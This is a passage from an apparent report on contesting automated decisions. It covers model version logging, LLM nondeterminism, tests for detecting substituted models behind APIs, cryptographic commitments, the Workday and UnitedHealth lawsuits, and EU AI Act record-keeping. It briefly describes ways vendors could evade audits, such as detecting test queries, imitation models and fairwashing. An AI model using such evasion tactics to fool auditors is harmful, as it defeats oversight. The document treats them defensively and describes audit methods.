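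The prompt has to stay the same throughout, because a change in wording can also change the answer. The prompt is part of the configuration, so the developer's version number does not cover it. To measure its effect, a researcher can keep the version fixed and compare several prompts, again running each one several times.

Knowing the model version is less useful for contesting a single result when answers vary randomly, because rerunning the same version with the same prompt may give a different answer even if nobody made a mistake. The 60–40 split itself would give the candidate a better argument, since an employer would find it hard to justify rejecting someone on the basis of one run. Logs and other technical means can confirm which version ran, but that doesn't justify basing a decision on an unstable answer.

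### What people want to know before they contest a decision

A model version can affect a result without being what the person most wants to know. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Most lived or had their rental property in the Netherlands or Spain. The interviews used a system that Amsterdam had planned, but not deployed, to estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental.

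Each participant read a fictional letter from their city. It warned them about an illegal rental, mentioned a possible penalty of €21,750 and disclosed that the city used an AI system. They then received a sheet describing the system's purpose, data, type of model and performance. The sheet also listed the factors behind the result, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

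All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The list of factors did not satisfy them because it gave no reason they could respond to. One wanted to know which rule they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had complied with it.

Participants' interest in the system itself depended on what they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly did not want to learn how it worked, since they couldn't see how to use the information. Those who knew more asked about the data. Only people with experience of research or work on fairness in AI tended to want details of the model and its development. Some participants would question the system if it wrongly flagged them for renting out the home, because they would find it hard to prove that they had not.

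The reported needs do not include a version number. This is weak evidence that people would not want one, because neither the letter nor the sheet mentioned versions. The participants were also highly educated, and the case was hypothetical. Some said they would not normally have read the sheet.

One finding does suggest that knowing the version could help people challenge a system together. Participants thought that challenging the system, as opposed to their own result, would work better as a group, and some wanted to compare cases to find repeated errors. The group would need to know whether the same version had flagged all its members. Otherwise it could mistake the effects of an update for random errors, as in the table of comparison cases from the Austrian dispute.

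Yurrita Semperena's (2025) dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, also reports a larger online study, in which explanations and a way to appeal made people see a decision process as fairer. However, people can think a process is fair and still lose an appeal they should have won.

No experiment appears to have tested whether disclosure makes challenges succeed more often. Researchers could randomly assign refused applicants to receive only the reasons, the reasons and the version number, or the reasons and a way to re-run the decision. They would then count how many refusals were overturned in each group, and have independent experts check how many of those refusals had been wrong.

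## Proving which version made a decision: logs, re-running and cryptographic proof

A version number on a refusal notice doesn't prove which version made the decision, and it can be wrong even if nobody is lying. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before an election, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that officials have often used updated, uncertified software to get bug fixes or new functions. Similarly, a lender's notices could still show "version 2" after an engineer installs version 3. The simplest check is to run the decision again and see whether the result is the same.

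### What a log entry must hold

Citron's audit trails would list the rules a program applied. A log for re-running also has to preserve the materials the program worked on.

| What the log records | Why re-running needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The program must receive the same values, including any mistakes |
| Hash of the model file | Identifies the exact code and parameters |
| Configuration | A different cut-off or comparison group can change the result |
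| Prompt | A language model needs the full text, including instructions the applicant never saw |
| Retrieved data | The database may have changed since, so the log needs a copy, not a link |
| Random seed | Reproduces any random choices |
| Date and time | Shows which version and settings should have been in use |
| Output | Gives the second run something to match |

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one weight from 6 to 8 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the original hash. The hash changes even if a developer decides that a change is too minor for a new version number, as New York's DNA laboratory might have done. It also changes if someone corrects a spelling mistake in the code, so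 a new hash does not show that the change mattered.

A program can compute all the "random" values it needs from a small number called a seed. Kroll and colleagues describe a US visa lottery whose software instead took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw, even with the source code. Systems that learn from every case are also difficult to re-run, because the model may have changed by the time the next applicant arrives. The deployer would have to save the model's state for each decision.

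In the worked example, suppose the log contains two late payments, three years in the job, the hash of version 2 and a score of 56. An expert runs the version 2 file on those inputs. A score of 60 would show that something in the log is wrong. A score of 56 would be less conclusive, because a program with a starting figure of 56 and a weight of 6 for late payments would give the same result. Re-running other logged decisions would distinguish the two programs. For one late payment and three years in the job, version 2 gives 64 and the other program gives 62.

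### Why identical settings can give different answers

A language model's answers vary partly by design. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The deployer can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest score.

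The scores themselves can still vary between identical requests, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real models keep more digits but perform billions of operations. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

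The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines that answers are inconsistent mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. A job applicant's result can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

Thinking Machines published code that does the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs without this fix and only one with it, but the fix required about 34% more computing. That much extra computing seems reasonable for a decision about a job or a benefit.

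Only the server's operator can apply the fix. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to zero, sent 100 requests to several commercial services and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. An expert's failure to reproduce a refusal word for word is therefore poor evidence that the log names the wrong version. Running the model many times and measuring how often it refuses is a better test.

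### Models behind a vendor's service

Many deployers don't have the model file. They send each request to a vendor's server and receive text, so their logs can identify the model only by the name they requested. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, notes that vendors offer the same model under several names. A dated name refers to one snapshot, while an alias, often ending in "-latest", moves to a newer version when the vendor releases one. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's alias "gpt-4" moved from the March version to the June version. An employer that logs only an alias needs the vendor's release history to work out which model it used.

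An employer can use a dated model name to re-run old decisions only until the vendor retires the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but keeping the weights doesn't mean it will run them for a rejected candidate. An employer that uses a downloadable model can store the file, log its hash and re-run a decision years later without the developer's help.

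Customers also have no practical way to confirm that a dated name still leads to the same model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this would cost about $0.14 a year per service, so an employer could afford to do it and keep the results with its decision logs. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

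The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so some of the 37 changes may not have involved a new model. A change in configuration can also matter more than an update. In three incidents in 2025, the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before the user's message. The developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The model's version number would not have revealed any of these incidents.

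### Testing for substitution

A vendor may also supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A common way to cut costs is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends about 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects around 10 answers per prompt from each. The two models differ if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, by a margin too large to be chance.

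In simulations, the test detected quantized or otherwise altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Newer tests use even simpler questions, such as asking for a random colour. Suppose a trusted copy answers "red" 600 times in 1,000, while the service answers "red" 20 times in 50. If both were the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 audits. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked five questions of this type 50 times each. For the four models they examined in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

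That average is a poor measure of false alarms because 15 of the 16 cases behind each figure were substitutions. The test could have wrongly flagged up to 8% of honest services and still averaged 99.5%. It is designed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Miao and colleagues also found that different settings could trigger an alarm even when the service used the right model.

Bruckner tested 165 models with one-word answers and reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning the test can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accept 7.3% of false ones. If 50 of 1,000 services were using a substitute model, the test at that setting would catch about 46 of them but also wrongly flag about 69 others. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the vendor for records, and would be weak evidence in court without them.

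A substitute model is harder to detect when it supplies only some of the answers. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test developed by Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a quantized substitute. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model, and reports detecting low rates of substitution with few requests. A vendor could respond by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions another countermeasure, GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's characteristic answers.

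The problem seems worst among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These companies sell cheap access and get around regional restrictions, so a bank is less likely to use them than a student. But a small firm that used one could log the wrong model for every decision without knowing it.

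All these tests examine a service on the day of the test, but a rejected candidate wants to know about one past decision. A single rejection contains far too little information to identify a model. If the employer had logged thousands of outputs, an expert could compare them with new outputs from the version the employer named, provided a working copy still existed.

### A sealed commitment to the rule

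Even when a log is complete, the party whose decision is in dispute owns it and could rewrite it. Kroll and colleagues propose preventing this with a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't require publishing the decision rule. A commitment works like a document in a sealed envelope. Others can see that it exists but can't read it, and the owner can't change it later.

An ordinary hash would not hide a formula as short as the lender's, because a competitor could hash every plausible set of weights until one matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value. The owner later reveals this value, as part of an "opening key", to prove which formula it committed to.

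For the lender, the scheme would work like this:

1. Before it decides any applications, the lender seals its formula and its cut-off of 58 in commitment A. It publishes A somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.
2. For each application, it seals the inputs in commitment B and the result in commitment C.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. The statement is that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the result in C.
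4. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof with a computer. They can also check that the lender used the same A for everyone.
5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments, under a protective order if necessary. The opening keys show whether the lender has produced the original rule and inputs.

Suppose a regulator approved version 1 and the lender sealed it, then secretly switched to version 2. Under version 2, the applicant with two late payments and three years in the job scores 56 and is refused. Under the sealed version 1, the same applicant scores 60, which is a pass, so the lender cannot produce a valid proof of the refusal.

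For an applicant with one late payment and the same three years, both versions give a pass. If the lender sealed only the outcome in C, and not the score, its proof would succeed even though it had run the wrong version. The proof shows that the approved rule leads to this result, not which file was on the server. This does not harm an applicant who wants to contest the result, because the switch did not change it.

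Kroll and colleagues apply the scheme to the visa lottery, which distributes 50,000 US visas a year. The State Department initially reported incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management, and some applicants suspect the Department of favouritism. Publishing the applications would violate people's privacy. Under the proposal, the Department would publish commitments to the software and the applications, then draw the seed partly from a source it did not control, such as a public ceremony. Each applicant could then verify the draw without seeing anybody else's data. Proving that the Department had not added fake applicants would still be difficult.

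An organisation could also destroy its opening key or refuse to hand it over. A court could then assume that the contents would have hurt the organisation's case, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. To make back-dating harder, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter.

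### What proofs cost, and the hardware alternative

A proof for the lending formula would take little computation because the formula has only a few operations. A large language model performs billions, and the proof has to cover them all. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) reports proving times of 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and about 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion. Checking the Llama-2-7B proof takes 2.36 seconds. Newer designs split up the work so that many computers can do it at once. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, gives each layer of the network its own proof of about 6.9 kilobytes, though that figure is for small networks.

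Anchuri and colleagues consider such delays unacceptable for everyday use, where answers usually take seconds. At 388 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 applications would occupy one machine for 45 days. But few people contest a refusal, so a lender could publish the commitments when it makes each decision and produce the proof only if the applicant asks. Six minutes matters little in a dispute that may last months. Sealing the model is also largely a one-time task. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of how a developer trained a model, notes that a commitment to released weights can be reused in many later audits.

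Anchuri and colleagues offer a faster method that checks only a sample of the calculation. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values the model computed. The checker then picks a random path from the output back to the input and tests whether each value on it follows from the real weights. This takes milliseconds but reveals some of the model's internal values. It also detects a substituted model only if that model behaves very differently from the real one, which is a serious weakness here because two successive versions of a scoring model may produce the same result for almost everyone.

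Secure hardware is another option. Some recent chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the server's owner cannot alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and model loaded there and signs it with a key from its manufacturer, a process called attestation. The customer compares the hash with the one the developer published.

| Method | Reported cost | Main limitation |
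|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model | Too slow for every decision by a large model |
| Sampling check | Milliseconds | Can miss a similar version; reveals parts of the model |
| Attestation | Under 3% less output on a busy server | The customer must trust the chip's maker |

The attestation figure comes from Cai and colleagues, who ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia chip with 64 simultaneous requests. With a single request, the loss was 15%. They consider secure hardware the most robust option, but vendors must choose to offer it, and customers need a way to verify the hashes.

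Attestation is practical today for far more decisions than zero-knowledge proofs are, but the deployer has to obtain it when the decision is made and save it with the log entry. The deployer can produce a zero-knowledge proof after somebody complains, as long as it has kept the model, the inputs and the opening keys.

### The right version can still be wrong

If the lender recorded a late payment by mistake, it can still prove that version 2 gives a score of 56 for two late payments, even though the refusal is wrong. The applicant has to see the inputs to discover the mistake, so the lender should at least give each applicant the opening key to commitment B.

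Proving that the lender followed its rule also does not make the rule accurate, lawful or fair, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in wider social processes, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. For example, a formula that rewards years in the job may disadvantage people who left work to raise children, even if the lender applies it with perfect consistency.

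Cryptographic proof does help with one kind of unfairness. Anchuri and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one on its customers. If the company has to use the same commitment for the audit and for real decisions, it cannot switch models unnoticed. The applicant then knows the audit's findings apply to the model used to refuse their application. If the auditors found that model inaccurate for people with short work histories, the company's proof would strengthen the applicant's case.

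## Hiring and health insurance lawsuits: finding the tool through discovery, 2023 to 2026

A company can keep complete logs of its models without ever showing them to the people it turns down. Private employers and insurers have no constitutional due process obligations, so a rejected applicant or patient who wants the logs usually has to sue under a law the company may have broken and request them in discovery.

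Before discovery, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case. In federal court, the case continues only if the complaint alleges enough facts to make the claim plausible. People who suspect that software rejected them must therefore describe what it did before they can get the documents that explain it. Derek Mobley faced this problem in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software.

### Mobley's two complaints

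Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, which employers use to manage hiring. Every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He knew which platform he had used, but not which employers had switched on its screening features.

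Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let the plaintiff amend it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". She also thought one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity.

Mobley still could not describe the algorithm in his second complaint, so he pointed to rejections that had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin held that the software was plausibly rejecting him automatically for a reason other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of the rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained the software on biased data.

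In July 2024 the judge let Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday go ahead. She ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers that had delegated rejecting candidates to it, but not as an employment agency. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, but Mobley could ask to restore them if discovery produced evidence of intent, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains.

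Few applicants have a hundred rejections to compare. Someone who was rejected from one job during working hours would have had much less to put in a complaint, even if the same software had screened them.

### Which employers used which features

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Eligible applicants had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", a phrase quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Applicants could not tell whether they qualified, because they did not know which employers used Workday's AI features.

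The three features were Candidate Skills Match, which rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job; Spotlight, which helps recruiters review candidates; and Fetch, which suggests people for open positions. Workday obtained Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024, a year after Mobley sued. It argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. On July 29, 2025, Lin included people screened by HiredScore anyway and left the differences for a later stage. HR Dive reported that Workday had to list the customers that had enabled those features.

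Workday objected that disclosing its customers could hurt its competitive position. In her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), Lin acknowledged that revealing even the general customer list might harm the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a procedure to limit that harm:

1. Workday gives an independent administrator a list of the employers that used its AI features between September 2020 and September 2025.
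2. Applicants type in the names of employers they applied to, and the administrator tells them whether they may join the lawsuit.
3. The two sides then ask the employers whether the software had recommended each person who joined.

An applicant who entered ten employers would learn that at least one had used an AI feature, but the order does not require the administrator to say which employer, feature or version. Lin also did not decide whether Mobley's lawyers would see the list. The ruling that Workday must identify the customers using HiredScore came 29 months after the first complaint.

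Differences between versions could still matter, possibly to Workday's advantage. Lin allowed the group claim because Mobley had plausibly shown that a common policy affected everyone in the group. If the three features, or successive versions of one feature, differed in how they treated older applicants, Workday can argue that the group should be broken up. The applicants would then need version records to respond. Postponing this argument was sensible because only Workday knew in July 2025 how its algorithms differed.

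### Bias tests and applicants' data

The applicants next asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for data about the people its customers had screened. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

Beeler accepted that attorney-client privilege covered the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday therefore did not need to claim a trade secret to protect them. A court can let an expert see a trade secret under a protective order, but the other side normally cannot see privileged material at all. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by stating in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Beeler also relied on the fact that Workday had not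 given the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to submit such tests might make the privilege harder to claim.

The employers owned the data about applicants, because under Workday's standard contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Beeler found that Workday therefore did not control the data in the sense that discovery requires. The applicants had already subpoenaed some employers, which told them to ask Workday. To re-run a decision, an expert would need material from both Workday and the employer, and each can refer the request to the other.

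Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports about its own workforce that it had prepared for federal equal-employment agencies. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so the reports could show whether the company knew of possible disparities.

In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed but struck out a new theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring, according to a second article by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. More than three years after Mobley sued, the case had produced the names of three features and a confidential list of their users, but no finding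 on whether the software discriminated.

### nH Predict: who made the decision?

The patients who sued the health insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 could name the software in their first complaint. They alleged that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth had used a program called nH Predict to cut off older patients' care after they left hospital. These patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide federal health insurance.

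UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid. The program uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will stay in a nursing facility. Care coordinators use the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay is still necessary. UnitedHealth Group argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that coordinators can approve care but only physicians can deny it, and that physicians do so without relying on the program.

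Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the breach of contract claims proceed, since UnitedHealth's policy documents state that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, partly to avoid delay and duplicated work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

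The patients asked for everything about the program's development and use, including its source code. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on their requests in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* on March 9, 2026.

| What the patients requested | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and on its goals, design, approval and use | UnitedHealth must produce them |
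| Names of the people who developed and approved it | UnitedHealth must produce them |
| Records of the company's internal AI Review Board about it | UnitedHealth must produce them |
| Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | UnitedHealth may withhold them |
| Names of all staff involved in ending coverage | UnitedHealth must name those involved in 300 patients' cases |

Elkins was not persuaded that the source code was relevant to a contract claim, so the patients lost on this point. Elkins did not treat the code as a trade secret, and an offer to inspect it under a protective order would not have helped them.

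The ruling makes sense for the claim that survived. Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17, although the patient's doctors want more time. If this happened to hundreds of patients, the pattern would suggest that staff were following the program, and nobody would need the formula to see it. UnitedHealth would have broken its promise even if the estimates were accurate. But a patient trying to prove that 17 days was a bad estimate would need the rules and the version that produced it, and this order provides neither.

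The patients may still learn something about versions from the design and approval documents. UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth began working on its plans. Elkins ordered policy documents going back to January 2017, because a change in UnitedHealth's practices could be evidence of what the program did. The order cites a US Senate investigation that found the company's rate of denying claims for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth has also disclosed that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the program when reviewing advance requests for care. A version number would not necessarily reveal this change in how staff used nH Predict.

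By February 2026 UnitedHealth had handed over more than 5,500 documents, nearly 55,000 pages in all. The March order came almost 28 months after the complaint. In May the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company more time to comply and moved the deadline for the patients' experts on class certification to September. In August the two sides were still arguing over pricing documents and a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

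One of the patients, William Hull, died while the case was pending. In July his lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), asking the court to let his executors take his place. Estates already represented three of the other seven named plaintiffs.

### Eightfold: treating a job score as a consumer report

In January 2026, two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action against Eightfold, whose software rates job applicants for employers. They alleged that Eightfold compiles profiles of applicants and scores their likelihood of success from zero to five. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and its scores consumer reports under the federal statute that governs credit reports, a claim that does not require them to show that the algorithm was biased.

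That statute requires an employer to tell applicants that it will obtain a report and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors with the agency. A person who proves a wilful violation can recover between $100 and $1,000 without showing financial loss. The applicants therefore have to show what kind of company Eightfold is and what notices people received, which is easier for outsiders than showing how its model works.

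Eightfold has replied that it uses data that applicants share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. Its best argument is probably that it supplies software that employers use to assess their own applicants, rather than selling reports about them. The CFPB took a view closer to the applicants' in a 2024 circular on scores for workers, but later withdrew that circular along with its circulars on credit algorithms.

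If the applicants' theory succeeds, rejected candidates should be able to see their reports without suing, but they would still have no right to know which model version was used. The statute also lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file a person can request, so an applicant might get the score only when an employer supplies a copy of the report before rejecting them.

### Keeping an old version as evidence

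A lawsuit can last longer than the software it concerns. In US federal courts, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence relevant to it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic information is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge can tell a jury to assume the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

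If the lender in the worked example deleted version 2 after an applicant threatened to sue, a document containing the formula would be an adequate replacement. For a model with millions of parameters, the company would have to keep the model file itself, because a description would not be adequate and retraining might not reproduce the model's predictions.

The duty to preserve evidence starts only when a company has reason to expect a lawsuit, and by then the company may have overwritten the version involved in the decision. In the Workday case, for example, people may join over applications they made more than two years before Mobley sued. Federal rules require most private employers to keep job applications for a year, and longer after a discrimination charge, but they do not expressly cover a vendor's old models.

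The duty also covers only relevant evidence. Elkins ruled that nH Predict's rules and code were not relevant to the contract claims, so UnitedHealth can argue that it need not preserve old versions for that case. Those versions might no longer exist if a patient later brought a different claim.

No court appears to have penalised a company for discarding a hiring or insurance model it had replaced. The nearest precedent concerns a model's outputs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this endangered its users' privacy, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Keeping a model file raises fewer privacy problems than keeping millions of people's conversations, so a judge should be more willing to order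 it.

### Discovery or notice by default

Plaintiffs can use discovery to obtain information that no notice would contain. The patients suing UnitedHealth are entitled to the AI Review Board's records and the names of the program's developers, whom their lawyers can seek to question under oath. If a company claimed in its notice that a physician had made every decision, only this kind of evidence could show that the physician had merely approved the software's estimate.

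But discovery is available only to people who sue, and few will sue over one rejected job application. Both cases needed lawyers willing to work for years on a claim they might lose. Much of what they obtain may remain confidential, in which case it will not help the next applicant. Government investigators could do some of this work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025, however, President Trump directed the Commission to stop using disparate impact theory in its enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

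Notice by default, which some states now require, would address the problem that defeated Mobley's first complaint. If each rejection had named the feature that screened him, he could have told the judge whose tool he was challenging and which employers had used it. The court would have had less need for an administrator to match applicants with a secret list. Including the version would have helped applicants work out which of them had the same complaint. But the notice has to describe the particular application. If an employer writes only that it "may use AI," the applicant has to guess whether it did from the time of the rejection email, as Mobley had to.

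## The EU AI Act: version records for regulators, explanations for individuals

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require the kind of notice that Derek Mobley lacked. Companies and public bodies that use certain AI systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people, and anyone harmed by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation. Developers will also have to record each system's version, but in documents written for regulators. Most of these duties begin in December 2027.

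The Act's requirements for version records and explanations apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. According to recital 12, software that only follows rules written by people is not AI for the purposes of the Act. The hand-coded benefit rules that Citron criticised in Colorado would therefore probably fall outside it. The lending program would probably be covered if machine learning had produced its weights.

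### The version in the developer's documents

Before a developer (the Act's "provider") puts a high-risk system on the market, it must write technical documentation. *Annex IV* of the Act lists the required contents, which include "the version of the system reflecting its relation to previous versions", the versions of relevant software, any changes the developer planned in advance, and "relevant changes" it makes during the system's lifetime. The developer of the lending program would have to record that version 2 replaced version 1 and, if the change was relevant, that late payments now subtract eight points instead of six.

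This resembles the notice that New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered for each revision of the Alcotest firmware, except that New Jersey had to notify the public. Under Article 11 of the Act, developers write the documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess some systems before they go on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The developer must also sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* requires the declaration to include the system's name, its type and "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes it identifiable and traceable. A version number could serve as this reference, but so could a product code that stays the same through several updates. *Annex VIII* requires a similar reference for the EU's database of high-risk systems and has no separate field for the version.

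| Record | What identifies the version | Who can see it | Minimum time to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The version and its relation to earlier ones | Authorities and notified bodies | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Declaration of conformity | Name, type and any other "unambiguous reference" | Authorities, and usually the public through the database | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
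| Database entry | Trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" | The public, with exceptions | None stated |
| Logs | Nothing specific | Whoever controls them, and authorities on request | Six months |

### Six months of logs

Only the logs could connect a version to a decision about a particular person. Article 12, reproduced in *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, for purposes that include identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act does not specify what data to record. Its suggestions include using identifiers for datasets and training runs so that developers can reconstruct how they made a model.

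The Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as a police search for a face from security footage. These logs must record when the system was used, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match and who checked the result. Francisco Arteaga would have wanted most of this information, but even this list omits the software version.

Technical standards could fill the gap. The EU presumes that a developer that follows a harmonised standard complies with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The others, including a planned logging standard (ISO/IEC 24970), were still in development.

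Article 26 requires a deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for developers. Suppose the lending program goes on the market in January 2028 and a company using it refuses an applicant that March. In 2033 the developer must still have the documents describing versions 1 and 2, but the log showing which of them scored the applicant may have been deleted as early as September 2028. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet Austria lasted more than five years, far longer than the six-month minimum.

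Applicants can cite the word "appropriate" to argue for longer storage, since six months is short for a decision they can challenge in court years later. Banks must also keep their logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. The GDPR's limit on storing personal data can instead shorten the storage period.

### Looking up a system in the EU database

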